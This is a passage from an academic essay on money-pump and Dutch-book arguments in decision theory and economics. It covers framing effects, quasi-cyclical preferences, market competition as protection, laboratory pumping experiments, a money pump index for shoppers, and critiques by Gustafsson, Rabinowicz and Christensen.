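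A patient consultant would need less control over the wording. If newspapers switched between the two wordings at random, he could keep offering whichever programme she didn't have, without knowing which wording she had in mind, and she would accept about half the time. But he couldn't count on a profit from any particular pair of offers, and she would have many chances to notice that she was buying the same programme again.

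The consultant must also keep the minister from seeing the other description. In *Against extensionality*, José Luis Bermúdez (2022) reports that people in classic framing experiments usually back down when someone points out the effect, and that showing them both descriptions at once tends to remove it. The minister can produce the second description herself by subtracting 200 from 600. She is vulnerable only if she accepts the consultant's wording as given. *Decision making in Economics* describes this passive acceptance as the basic effect of framing.

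### Does the exploiter know more?

A framing pump also makes the requirement of matched knowledge harder to meet. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) illustrates this with an example from McNeil and colleagues (1982), who asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer and gave the results as either survival rates or death rates. In the paper's model, an option is a piece of text, such as "if these survival rates hold, have surgery". If the agent's theory, the set of statements it accepts, doesn't include the claim that the survival rates and the death rates are equivalent, the agent has no reason to treat the survival-rate text and the death-rate text as the same option. Choosing differently in the two cases is then not inconsistent by the agent's own standards.

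An exploiter who knows about the equivalence is then better informed than the agent. He resembles the bookie who has seen how the coin landed, except that the agent could have worked out the missing fact by reasoning alone. The minister's loss looks like carelessness because the sum is so easy, but it would look more like bad luck if the equivalence took a page of algebra to work out.

Sher and McKenzie point out in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects* that wording can "leak" facts relevant to the choice, as when a speaker's decision to mention lives saved suggests that the programme is a good one. A listener who responds to such a hint isn't mistakenly treating equivalent options as different. An exploiter who sends false hints is deceiving her.

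Sellers control how products are described, but usually only for a short time. In *Contracts with Framing*, Salant and Siegel (2018) note that buyers encounter a seller's framing only at the point of sale, so the extra appeal it gives a product probably fades. This helps buyers who can return the goods for a refund. It also means that, to run a money pump, the exploiter has to be present with a new description each time he wants the agent to trade.

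### Knowing both descriptions and still preferring

So far, the remedy for framing has been to notice that two descriptions fit the same option. Bermúdez thinks that people can sometimes notice this and rationally go on valuing the option differently. His main example is Agamemnon, the Greek king whose fleet can't sail to Troy until he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. According to Bermúdez, Agamemnon has two preferences:

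- He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people.
- He prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter.

Agamemnon knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls preferences like Agamemnon's quasi-cyclical. He argues that they don't form a true cycle, because people prefer outcomes under a description, not outcomes as such. He agrees that the responses to the disease problem are mistakes. But he thinks Agamemnon has conflicting reasons, each visible only under one description, and would miss something important if he considered only one.

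A priest could exploit Agamemnon by charging him a fee for each change of orders. When the priest talks of murder, Agamemnon pays to cancel the sacrifice. When the priest talks of Artemis, Agamemnon pays to reinstate it. The priest needs to offer only the choice between the sacrifice and failing the fleet, and he can repeat that offer until somebody carries out the order. Because he never has to offer the impossible choice between following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter, Agamemnon can't use the defence that saves Broome's traveller.

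Ivanković (2022) raises the same worry in his review of Bermúdez's book *Frame It Again*. He observes that most of Bermúdez's agents are undecided. If their preferences simply moved them to act, and they could reverse their choices as a money pump requires, they might end up in similar loops. He wonders whether quasi-cyclical preferences are only considerations that an agent weighs before forming a preference.

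Bermúdez can answer that his ideal reasoner keeps both descriptions in mind, so the priest can't control which one is active. But then Agamemnon can't use the two preferences to decide what to do. Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, concludes that at least one of them isn't a preference. Dohrn argues that someone who deliberately and voluntarily does one thing instead of another doesn't prefer the other. When Macbeth kills King Duncan, he shows that he prefers doing so. His later remorse may express an earlier conflicting wish or a change of mind.

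Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, objects that Agamemnon knows both descriptions fit the same outcome, which undermines the attempt to confine his preferences to described outcomes. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, would treat such preferences as holding only when other things are equal. Agamemnon would then prefer obeying Artemis to failing his fleet only if nothing else were at stake. An exploiter couldn't trade on that preference, because the life of Agamemnon's daughter is always at stake too.

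Bermúdez's agents seem safe from the priest only to the extent that their quasi-cyclical preferences don't guide their actions. An agent who acts on the description he last heard is as exploitable as the minister, even though he understands what is happening.

Being able to change the description can also help an agent. In a 1975 experiment that Bermúdez describes, Mischel and Baker asked children to wait for a larger treat while a smaller one was available. Children told to think of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds waited 13 minutes on average, while those told to think of them as yummy and chewy waited 5. An adult who chooses the less tempting description for herself has a defence against anyone who offers her the more tempting one.

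### A mug worth between $5 and $10

Sher and McKenzie give a simpler defence of some framing effects, based on incomplete preferences. They imagine someone who values a mug at between $5 and $10 but has no exact price at which she would be indifferent. If she buys it for $8 under one description but not under another, neither choice is a mistake, because neither option is better by her own values. They say that in such cases framing effects in a single choice are neither good nor bad, but repeated choices raise subtler problems.

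Those problems appear once the mug can be resold. Suppose a flattering description leads her to buy it for $9, and a disparaging one then leads her to sell it for $6. Both prices are within her range, so each trade is permissible on its own, but together they leave her $3 poorer and without the mug. The dean's two-offer pump had the same structure, but the candidate might stop after the first trade. Descriptions can remove that weakness because they let the exploiter influence which permissible choice the buyer makes.

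She can protect herself by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down, a rule that Petersen's work suggests. Selling the mug for $6 would leave her with no mug and $3 less than if she had never bought it, so she keeps it. The rule works however the options are described, because it compares only what she would own and how much she would have paid.

### Beliefs that never meet

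People can also answer the same factual question differently depending on how someone asks it. The philosopher David Lewis described his own case in 1982. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Lewis explained that his beliefs had been divided into internally consistent fragments that guided him in different situations. He didn't use all three beliefs in the same situation until he noticed the conflict.

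In *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo argue that to predict what someone will do, we need to say what information is available to her for each purpose, not only what information she has. Deciding whether to take a bet is one such purpose, and different information can be available to her for different bets.

Suppose a bookie asks a quiz player what she would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if Oman is a country, and she says 99 cents. Later he asks what she would charge him for a ticket that pays $1 if any country has an English name beginning with O. She can't think of one and says 20 cents. He sells her the first ticket and buys the second from her at those prices, which guarantees her a loss of at least 79 cents. If Oman is a country, both tickets pay $1 and the payouts cancel, so she loses 79 cents. If it isn't, her ticket pays nothing, and she loses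 79 cents plus another $1 if some other country's name begins with O.

The bookie needs both bets to remain in force together, but he also needs her to consider them separately. If he had offered both tickets at once, the word "Oman" on the first would have reminded her of the answer to the second. Like the consultant with his two wordings, he succeeds only if he chooses what she sees each time.

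It is hard to say whether he knows more than the quiz player does. She knows everything he knows when she is answering a question about Oman, but not when she is trying to think of a country that begins with O. The condition of matched knowledge assumes that a person either has a piece of information or lacks it, but she has it for one bet and lacks it for the other.

One way to apply the condition is to ask whether she could write out the bookie's plan before he starts. If she could, she would see both tickets together and notice the problem. If she couldn't, he is relying on information she can't recall when she needs it, and her loss shows that her memory is imperfect. It is less clear that the loss shows anything wrong with either of her prices, since 20 cents is a reasonable price for someone who has searched her memory and found nothing.

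## Whether markets supply the linked trades

The dean is the only person offering contracts, and no second bookie gives the racegoer a better price. Most real buyers can choose between sellers, which limits how much any one seller can make from a buyer's mistake. The economist David Laibson illustrates this in his slides *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018). If you think that eating an apple will save your life, you may value it at $10 million, but the mistake costs you nothing because competing shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. The mistake will cost you money if you think that only one farmer's apples will save you and he knows you think so.

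### One trader or many

Laibson's main example is a consumer who lives for three days and starts with 3 units of food for the first day, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. She gives the present twice the weight of any later day:

- On day one, her utility is ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃), where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she eats on each day.
- On day two, it is ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃.

On day one she therefore wants to eat equal amounts on days two and three, and she wrongly expects to want the same on day two. When day two comes, she wants to eat twice as much that day as on day three.

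The table shows her food for the three days, first when she deals with a single trader and then when traders compete.

| Stage | Single trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day one | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day two | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The single trader gives her the cheapest bundle that she finds as good as the one she has. She ends up with less food on every day, and he keeps about a third of a unit. He can make her strictly prefer each trade by adding a tiny amount of food.

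The trader doesn't have to predict the buyer's change of mind. Laibson models a sequence of traders who each make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. But somebody must reach her on both days, and she must still own on day two the food she bought on day one. Foresight would also protect her, because if she knew how she would choose on day two, the cheapest bundle she would accept on day one would be the one she already has.

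Now suppose competition brings prices to the point where a unit of food on any day trades for one unit on any other day. Her 6 units buy her 3 for today and 1.5 for each later day. On day two she exchanges half a unit of day-three food for half a unit to eat at once, and she is back where she started. She has changed her mind just as before, but nobody has made money from it.

Rivals protect her because each of them would rather take a small profit than lose her business. The single trader first offers her 5.83 units for her 6. A rival could offer 5.9 and still gain, and another could then offer 5.95. Once competition has removed all the profit, every trade swaps food for other food of equal market value. Her final bundle is therefore worth as much as the one she started with, so it can't contain less food for every day.

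Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general version of this. In a competitive equilibrium, where traders take prices as given and supply meets demand, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with. The theorem holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour, but it requires their preferences to be separable over time, which means that utility is a sum of separate amounts for each day. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, add that consumers must correctly anticipate future prices.

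### When today's meal affects tomorrow's choice

Laibson and Yariv also give an example in which preferences are not separable and the theorem fails. On day one, the consumer cares only about how much she will eat on day three. On day two, her utility is

ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, with α between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose α is ½, food costs the same every day, and she eats nothing on day one. If she enters day two with 1 unit, she will eat all of it that day, but if she enters with half a unit, she will save all of it for day three. Having more food on day two makes her leave less for day three, so on day one she wants to be poorer.

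She can't solve the problem by eating the surplus on day one, because that too would make her less willing to save on day two. Suppose she starts with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 units for the three days. Her best plan, by her day-one preferences, is to give up 0.4 units and eat nothing until day three, when she will have 0.5. She ends up with less on every day than she started with, although she predicted her own behaviour correctly and no trader overcharged her. Selden and Wei confirm that such a loss can occur at equilibrium prices.

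Separability is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Selden and Wei prove that certain consumers with non-separable preferences are also safe in a competitive equilibrium, where they buy what someone with a single, unchanging set of preferences would buy.

The consumer who started with (3, 2, 1) has this property too. Applied to her, Selden and Wei's formula gives the unchanging utility function

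ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃.

Someone with this function and 6 units to spend at equal prices would also choose 3, 2 and 1. An observer who saw only what each of them ate could not tell them apart, but one of them would lose food to a single trader.

Laibson describes two versions of an argument that some economists make from money pumps. In one, people with unusual preferences will go bankrupt, so they can't matter much to the economy. In the other, we rarely see people making trades that impoverish them, so the preferences that would lead to such trades must be rare. Neither conclusion follows if competition among sellers protects people with these preferences, and that competition may be why we rarely see such trades.

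### Losses that competition leaves in place

Competition removes the trader's profit, but trading itself usually still costs something, and somebody has to pay for it. Suppose the consumer pays a fee of 0.1 units per trade, which only covers the broker's expenses. On day one she pays the fee and buys 2.95, 1.475 and 1.475 units for the three days. On day two she pays it again and ends up with (2.95, 1.9, 0.95), which is less on every day than she started with.

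If she had foreseen the second trade, she would have avoided the first and kept (3, 2, 1). This fits Yariv and Laibson's (2004) conclusion, in an earlier version of the paper, that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people have inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour.

People can also lose in a competitive market without any Dutch book. In another of Laibson's examples, the same consumer starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5). At equal prices she again has 6 units to spend, so she again ends up with (3, 2, 1). She eats more on day one than she would have without trading, so this isn't a Dutch book. But she is worse off by the preferences she has on each of the three days:

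| Preferences on | Utility of (2.5, 2, 1.5) | Utility of (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Day one | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Day two | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Day three | 0.41 | 0 |

She knows on day one that she will move food from day three to day two, so the best she can do is eat 3 units now. Even with this foresight, she is worse off than if the market had never opened. A binding contract could protect her, but Laibson lists several difficulties. She has to see that she needs one, it must allow for unexpected events, and third parties must not offer her a way out of it later.

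I find this case more troubling for the money-pump argument than the theorem is. The usual test for exploitation is whether someone ends up with less of everything, and by that test she has not been exploited.

Competition also protects people less when they don't look at the whole price. Laibson describes a model, from his work with Xavier Gabaix, in which banks charge fees that some customers don't foresee. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to run, half the customers run up $80 in such fees, and the other half avoid them with $10 worth of effort. Competition pushes the price down to $60, where the bank breaks even. The careless customers pay $140 in total, and the careful ones pay $60 plus their effort.

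An honest bank that charged $100 and no fees would attract nobody. Careless customers don't realise they are paying $140 at their current bank, and if the honest bank explained this to them, they would do better to stay and avoid the fees. The first purchase leads to the later charges, much as one of the dean's trades leads to the next, and competition between banks doesn't prevent this.

### Experiments that pump people

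Economists have also run money pumps on people in laboratories. They usually exploit preference reversal, an inconsistency between the gamble someone chooses and the prices they put on gambles. One well-known pair of gambles is:

- The P-bet gives a 35-in-36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise loses $1.
- The $-bet loses $1.50 with a chance of 25 in 36, and otherwise wins $16.

Many people choose the P-bet over the $-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet. Few make the opposite mistake.

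Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien turned preference reversal into a money pump in 1985. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003), a review of such experiments, describes the trades. Suppose a participant prefers the P-bet but prices it at $3 and the $-bet at $5. The experimenter sells him the $-bet for $5, swaps it for the P-bet, and buys the P-bet back for $3, which leaves him with no bet and $2 less than he started with.

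Participants chose between the bets in six pairs and priced each bet, then repeated both tasks. The experimenters didn't tell them about the pump, but said they might have to carry out any trade that fitted their answers. In one group, the experimenters pumped each participant with real money at the end of each run, once for every reversal.

| Group | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price gap, first run | Average price gap, second run |
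|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Braga concludes that being pumped made people less inconsistent. Reversals fell by a third in the pumped group and by only a ninth in the other group. But the pumped group also started with more reversals, and the two groups had almost the same number in the second run. The price gaps shrank in both groups. So the experiment gives some evidence that people learn from being pumped, but most of the inconsistency remained after one round of losses.

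Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu used a harsher design in 1990. They showed each of 83 people one pair of bets and pumped anyone who reversed, repeating the same pair until the answers were consistent, before moving on to a second pair and a third. On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds. Only 5 of the 29 reversed on the second pair, and none did on the third. Among all 83 people, the share who reversed fell from 35% on the first pair to 19% on the second and 8% on the third.

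Braga points out that these participants never had a chance to play the bets, so it didn't matter to them which bet they really preferred. They only had to give consistent answers. The experiment shows that people can quickly learn to avoid a visible pump, which is a different skill from knowing what they want.

In both experiments, the experimenters linked the trades themselves. Participants had to trade at the prices they stated, just as the agent in a Dutch-book argument must accept any bet at her posted odds, and they could not refuse the last trade after noticing what it would lead to.

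### Whether the lesson spreads

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, asked people about gambles that the experimenters could exploit and about hypothetical ones, some with environmental prizes such as the chance to see a grizzly bear. Participants became more consistent about the hypothetical gambles too, although nobody could pump them on those answers. This suggests that they learned more than how to avoid one particular trap.

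They did so by lowering the values they put on risky gambles, while their preferences between the gambles stayed the same. This suggests that the original fault was mostly in the prices. An experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, which Braga describes, suggests the same. The experimenters asked people to choose between each bet and a sure sum between the two stated prices. In 620 cases of reversal, only 10% of the response patterns were truly cyclic. In about two-thirds, the person had priced the $-bet above the sure sum but then chose the sum over the bet.

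So most of these people were like the health minister whose choice depended on the wording, rather than the candidate with her cycle of contracts, because they answered differently when asked for a price than when asked for a choice.

People may learn the lesson of a money pump without losing any money. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, report that Cherry and Shogren got similar effects by explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples. They also found that pumping lowered the values people later put on unlikely prizes in other settings, which may reflect either a correction or general wariness.

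People in ordinary markets rarely learn to make their preferences consistent by being money-pumped. Loomes and colleagues think open money pumping usually occurs only in confidence tricks. They suspect people avoid those mainly by following simple rules, such as ignoring offers from strangers on the doorstep, rather than by making their preferences consistent.

They therefore studied repeated markets in which nobody exploits individual participants. In an earlier experiment of this kind, Cox and Grether had people sell each bet five times in a row at auction. Braga reports that in one type of auction, 75% of those who chose the P-bet put a higher price on the $-bet at first, but only 28% did by the fifth sale. But the second-lowest asking price set the market price in that auction, and participants tended to move their own prices towards the last market price, which lowered the high prices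 of the $-bet. They may have been copying the market rather than working out what the bet was worth to them.

Loomes and colleagues avoided this bias by using the median price, but six rounds of trading did almost nothing to remove the inconsistency. Of their 175 participants, 49 chose the P-bet but demanded more for the $-bet in the first round, and 42 did so in the sixth. When participants were buying instead of selling, the number rose from 39 to 41.

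Other evidence is more favourable to markets. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, found considerable evidence that market experience makes people more rational. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found that when people had a financial reason to answer truthfully, a model of stable preferences plus random error fitted their answers as well as any model could. If that is right, a money pump in these experiments mostly profits from random errors. An exploiter couldn't predict any particular error, but could wait for one if people were bound by their answers.

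### How much could an exploiter take from a shopper?

In their 2011 paper *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum introduce a "money pump index", which uses shopping records to measure how much money an exploiter could extract from ordinary shoppers.

Suppose a shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears in a week when apples cost $2 and pears $1. The next week the prices are reversed, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. She spends $10 each week, but could have bought the other basket for $8. Her first choice implies that she prefers the apple basket even when it costs $2 more, and her second implies the same about the pear basket. An exploiter could therefore charge her up to $2 to swap one basket for the other and up to $2 to swap back. The maximum gain is $4 on purchases of $20, so her index is 20%.

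In general, suppose a shopper buys baskets x₁ to xₙ at prices p₁ to pₙ, and could each time have afforded the next basket in the cycle. The index is

Σ pₖ · (xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ · xₖ,

where the basket after the last one is the first.

Echenique, Lee and Shum applied this index to two years of supermarket records from 494 US households. About 80% of the households were inconsistent at least once, but the index was typically around 6% of the spending involved. They concluded that the inconsistencies were common but not severe.

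Nobody took this money, and it is hard to see how anyone could have. The shopper has eaten the first basket before she buys the second, so she has nothing to trade back. An exploiter would also have to know both choices in advance, whereas the economists found them in the records afterwards. Her tastes may also have changed between the purchases, perhaps because she had guests who liked pears. The index therefore measures what a pump would yield if somebody could link the purchases while her tastes stayed the same.

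Even calculating the index can be difficult, because a long shopping record may contain a huge number of cycles. In a 2013 comment on the paper, Bart Smeulders and colleagues proved that computing the average over all the cycles is intractable in general. They also proved that the largest and smallest values are easy to compute, and an exploiter would need only the largest.

### Whether mistaken traders go broke

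People could also lose money slowly in a market, even if no one exploits them and no loss is certain. Economists have long suggested that traders with inaccurate beliefs lose their wealth to better-informed ones, until only the better-informed affect prices. Lawrence Blume and David Easley examine this idea in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006).

Blume and Easley's main result concerns complete markets, in which people can bet on any event by buying a claim to consumption at any date that pays only if events turn out in a particular way. They prove that whether a trader in such a market survives in the long run depends only on their patience and beliefs, not on their attitude to risk, and that among equally patient traders, those with accurate beliefs have the advantage.

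Two imaginary farmers show how this works. Each season is equally likely to be good or bad. Ada knows this, but Ben thinks that a good season has only a 40% chance. They are equally patient, and each has the utility function −1/c. If they can trade claims on every possible run of seasons, each buys more consumption for the runs they think likely. In equilibrium,

(Ben's consumption / Ada's consumption)² = k × (Ben's probability / Ada's probability),

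where the probabilities are those they gave at the start to the seasons that have in fact occurred, and k is a constant that depends on their starting wealth.

Ada gives a good season followed by a bad one a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and Ben gives it 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so each pair of good and bad seasons lowers the right-hand side by 4%. If half the seasons are good, Ben's consumption relative to Ada's falls to 36% of its initial level after 100 seasons and to below 1% after 500.

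But Ben's beliefs are coherent. He loses because they are wrong, though a run of bad seasons would make him richer than Ada for a while. The traders in Blume and Easley's theorem all maximise expected utility, so the theorem doesn't show that markets drive out people with incoherent beliefs or cyclic preferences.

When markets are incomplete, some of these bets aren't available, and Blume and Easley show that traders with accurate beliefs may no longer win. In the extreme case, Ada and Ben can't trade at all. Each can only eat their grain or plant it, and planted grain grows to 1.5 times its amount in a good season and shrinks to 0.9 times in a bad one. Suppose they both value each season at 90% of the one before. Given their utility function, the share of grain that each should plant is

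√(0.9 × E[1/R]),

where R is the growth factor and E is the average by that farmer's own beliefs. Ada plants 89.4% and Ben plants 91.7%. He expects worse harvests, so he saves more to protect himself from them.

Both farmers have the same weather, so Ben's stock grows about 2.5% faster than Ada's every season. After 100 seasons, the ratio of his grain to hers is more than 11 times what it was at the start, and eventually he has nearly all the grain. His mistake about the weather has made him rich because nobody could bet against him. Ada hasn't done anything wrong. She eats a larger share of her stock each season than Ben does of his because she prefers that plan.

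Even complete markets don't always favour traders with accurate beliefs. Jaroslav Borovička's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (2020) studies traders whose preferences are not separable over time. With some of these preferences, accurate and inaccurate traders both survive, and with others the less accurate trader can come to dominate the economy. As with Laibson and Yariv's theorem, the outcome depends on whether preferences are separable as well as on the market.

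## Whether a merely possible exploiter is enough

The candidate with cyclic preferences may never meet a dean who sells contracts, and competition may protect her from would-be exploiters. Gustafsson thinks this doesn't affect whether her preferences are rational. He relies on his Principle of Preferential Invulnerability: if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, then those preferences are irrational in every situation.

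The idea behind the principle is that nobody is rational by luck. Gustafsson compares it with the debate about moral luck, where philosophers ask, for example, whether a careless driver who hits someone is more to blame than an equally careless driver who gets home safely.

Suppose the candidate has a twin with the same preferences who works at a university where nobody trades contracts. The candidate pays her dean $20 to keep contract A, and the twin keeps hers for free. If rationality doesn't depend on luck, either both sisters are rational or neither is.

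If rationality doesn't depend on luck, the candidate and her twin are either both irrational or both rational, but that doesn't settle which. We could conclude that the twin's preferences are irrational too, because the candidate paid for something she already had, or that the candidate is merely unlucky in her dean, because the same preferences have never caused the twin any trouble. Gustafsson draws the first conclusion because he also holds that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. Someone who thought that paying the $20 was no more a sign of irrationality than paying a tax could agree that rationality doesn't depend on luck and still draw the second.

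### Which situations count

Because the principle covers every possible situation, the twin's preferences can't be defended on the grounds that exploiters are rare. They could be defended only if the pump were impossible, which is why Gustafsson calls his assumption that it is possible "substantial". The case of Broome's traveller, whose preference for mountaineering nobody could put to a choice, was one possible example of a pump that can't be built.

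Another comes from population ethics. Compare three possible populations:

- A is a large number of people with excellent lives.
- A-plus is the same people with the same lives, plus very many others whose lives are barely worth living.
- Z is everyone in A-plus, all with lives barely worth living but slightly better than the worst lives in A-plus, so that there is more well-being overall.

Many people prefer A to Z, Z to A-plus, and A-plus to A, which is a cycle. To use the upfront pump against them, an exploiter must have the power to bring about A-plus or Z at different points in the tree, with the same extra people in both. But on one view about identity, a person could have come into existence only through the exact causal history that produced them. If that is right, different routes through the tree would produce different people, and the pump is impossible.

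Gustafsson rejects this view. He compares it to the claim that each of us could die only in the way we actually will, which he finds implausible, and he argues that what is essential to a person shouldn't depend on the direction of time. So his case against these preferences rests partly on a metaphysical question unrelated to trade.

A principle that covers all possible situations also covers those with infinitely many offers. Suppose an exploiter makes an agent an endless series of offers, each adding to the money she has already received. The agent can stop at any point and keep what she has, but if she accepts every offer, she must give it all back and pay a fee. At each step, accepting one more offer and then stopping would leave her richer than stopping now. If rationality therefore required her to accept every offer, the principle would imply that preferring more money to less is irrational.

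Gustafsson answers with a proof by contradiction. If rationality required the agent to accept every offer, she would foresee at the first one that she would end up paying the fee, and accepting would be irrational. So rationality can't require it. She still can't avoid missing a sure gain, because wherever she stops, she could have had more, so he counts only exploitation, not a missed gain, as a sign of irrationality. In his sketch of what she should do, she refuses the first offer and leaves with no extra money, which is a strange result for someone who wants money, though nobody has exploited her.

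These cases don't show that the principle is false, but they show that it has little to do with whether preferences serve an agent well. Suppose an eccentric benefactor pays the twin $1,000 a year for having cyclic preferences, and nobody ever tries to pump her. Her preferences are still irrational under the principle. Derek Parfit objected to money-pump arguments on the grounds that cyclic preferences may have good effects. Gustafsson replies that he never argued that their effects were bad.

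Inconsistent beliefs can likewise be a mistake even if they never do any harm, as they would be if the twin believed two contradictory things about a distant planet. But we can identify that mistake without imagining a situation in which it harms her, whereas with cyclic preferences the imagined loss is supposed to reveal the mistake. If the loss is all that is wrong with cyclic preferences, the twin has nothing to correct, because she will never suffer it.

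### Well-grounded preferences that an exploiter can use

Rabinowicz showed that foresight doesn't always protect people with cyclic preferences, but he denies that being exploitable is enough to make those preferences irrational. He thinks we should judge an attitude by its grounds as well as by its consequences, and cyclic preferences can have good grounds.

In one of his examples, someone compares 100 options in 100 respects. Suppose the options are flats, and the respects are rent, light, noise and so on. The second flat is better than the first in 99 respects, the third is better than the second in 99, and so on up to the hundredth. But the first is also better than the hundredth in 99 respects. Someone who prefers whichever flat is better in almost every respect has a strong reason for each preference, but the preferences form a cycle.

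Rabinowicz also compares cyclic preferences with violations of Reflection, the principle that an agent should defer to her own future credences. Someone who expects to be brainwashed into being too sceptical has good reason to distrust her later beliefs. A persistent bookie can exploit her, but that doesn't show that her distrust is irrational.

He admits that people may reject the comparison, because the person facing the brainwashing expects her judgment to get worse, while the candidate expects to keep the same preferences. The 100 flats are therefore better evidence for his view. They don't prove that the cycle is rational, since there may be a good reason for each preference but not for having all of them. But an opponent must explain what is wrong with the combination.

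He ends with a dilemma for anyone who wants to base requirements of rationality on exploitation. Vulnerability to exploitation by bets offered all at once would show that something was badly wrong with an agent, but anyone with a little logical insight can add up the bets and refuse them. Exploitation over time is a real danger even to agents with foresight, but in his view it doesn't prove that they are irrational.

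If we have to weigh exploitability against good grounds, the likelihood of exploitation matters again, because a loss that will almost certainly never occur has little weight. Gustafsson can answer that he treats exploitation as a sign of a fault, not as a loss to be weighed. But then we should be able to describe the fault without mentioning an exploiter, and several philosophers have tried.

### Dutch books without bets

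According to David Lewis, the real trouble with the victim of a Dutch book is that they have "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". He said that Dutch-book arguments were never meant as warnings about bookies, and Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes his remark that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around".

This still describes a fault in how the agent values bets. In *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized* (1996), Christensen tries to find a fault in the beliefs themselves. He points out that an agent with no preferences could still have beliefs about the world. If she thought rain more likely than "rain or snow", something would be wrong with her beliefs, even though she had no interest in betting.

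His argument has three steps:

1. Other things being equal, a credence justifies treating certain odds as fair, or "sanctions" them. A credence of 2/3, for example, sanctions a bet at 2 to 1.
2. If someone could work out, without knowing any facts about the world, how to use a set of odds to inflict a sure loss, there is something wrong with those odds.
3. If a single set of beliefs sanctions each of the odds in such a set, there is something wrong with the beliefs.

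Nobody has to offer a bet, so the argument doesn't need access, contingent offers or matched knowledge. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* points out that offering someone a bet can change the credence the bookie wants to exploit. Suppose an agent has credence 0.9 that she will buy no bets today. A ticket that pays $1 if she buys none becomes worthless when she buys it, so if she paid 90 cents for it, she would lose the 90 cents. Christensen can set such cases aside, because his prices are fair only other things being equal and nobody has to trade at them.

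Christensen removes the exploiter but still assumes that the results of the bets combine. In the rain example, neither ticket's price guarantees a loss on its own, and the two prices are defective only together. A critic who rejects the package principle can therefore say that the credences sanction each price separately without sanctioning the pair.

Patrick Maher criticised the first step. According to Weatherson's *Begging the Question and Bayesians*, Maher showed that Dutch-book arguments of this kind tend to beg the question against their most interesting opponents. For example, someone with almost no evidence about the weather might give credence 0.3 to rain and 0.3 to no rain. She would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the same for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, but she wouldn't sell either for less than 70 cents. No bookie can make a sure profit at those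 prices. The standard argument relies on the premise that her credence of 0.3 makes 30 cents a fair price for selling as well as buying, which she denies.

Christensen anticipates part of this problem. He notes that he takes his link between credences and odds from expected utility theory, which already assumes coherent credences. He replies that people can find the link plausible without knowing any laws of probability, and he doesn't claim to have a conclusive proof. That is a reasonable defence for readers who share the intuition, but it gives the person with the two credences of 0.3 no reason to change them. Weatherson argues that Maher's own case for coherent credences begs the question in the same way. In *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001), Christensen later acknowledged that Dutch-book arguments depend on connecting beliefs to preferences, which don't clearly belong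 to the theory of knowledge.

### Moving the second visit to the first evening

Christensen's approach removes more of the linkage in the case of conditionalization. The bookie had to visit the racegoer in the evening and again after rain, when her rule of thumb had lowered her credence in Juniper to 0.4. Christensen proposes replacing the second visit with a conditional bet made during the first. The bookie would buy a Juniper ticket from her that evening for 40 cents, and the sale would be void if it didn't rain.

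| Bet, all made in the evening | Rain, Juniper wins | Rain, Juniper loses | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a Juniper ticket for $0.60, void if dry | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | $0 |
| Buys the rain ticket | +$0.10 | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Sells a Juniper ticket for $0.40, void if dry | −$0.60 | +$0.40 | $0 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

The payoffs are the same as before, but now the bookie doesn't have to return, and it doesn't matter whether anyone learns correctly that it rained. The conflict is also easier to see, because the racegoer has two prices for the same conditional ticket, 60 cents based on her conditional credence and 40 cents based on her rule.

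Her rule sanctions a price only if, that evening, she thinks 0.4 would be the reasonable credence to have after rain. Being disposed to have that credence isn't enough. Christensen imagines being disposed to believe that any friend who tries to give up smoking will succeed. Someone who knows he has this disposition needn't be willing to bet now that a friend will succeed. Adopting a rule for a reward isn't enough either, as in Maher's example of a superior being who offers eternal bliss to someone who comes to believe that pigs can fly.

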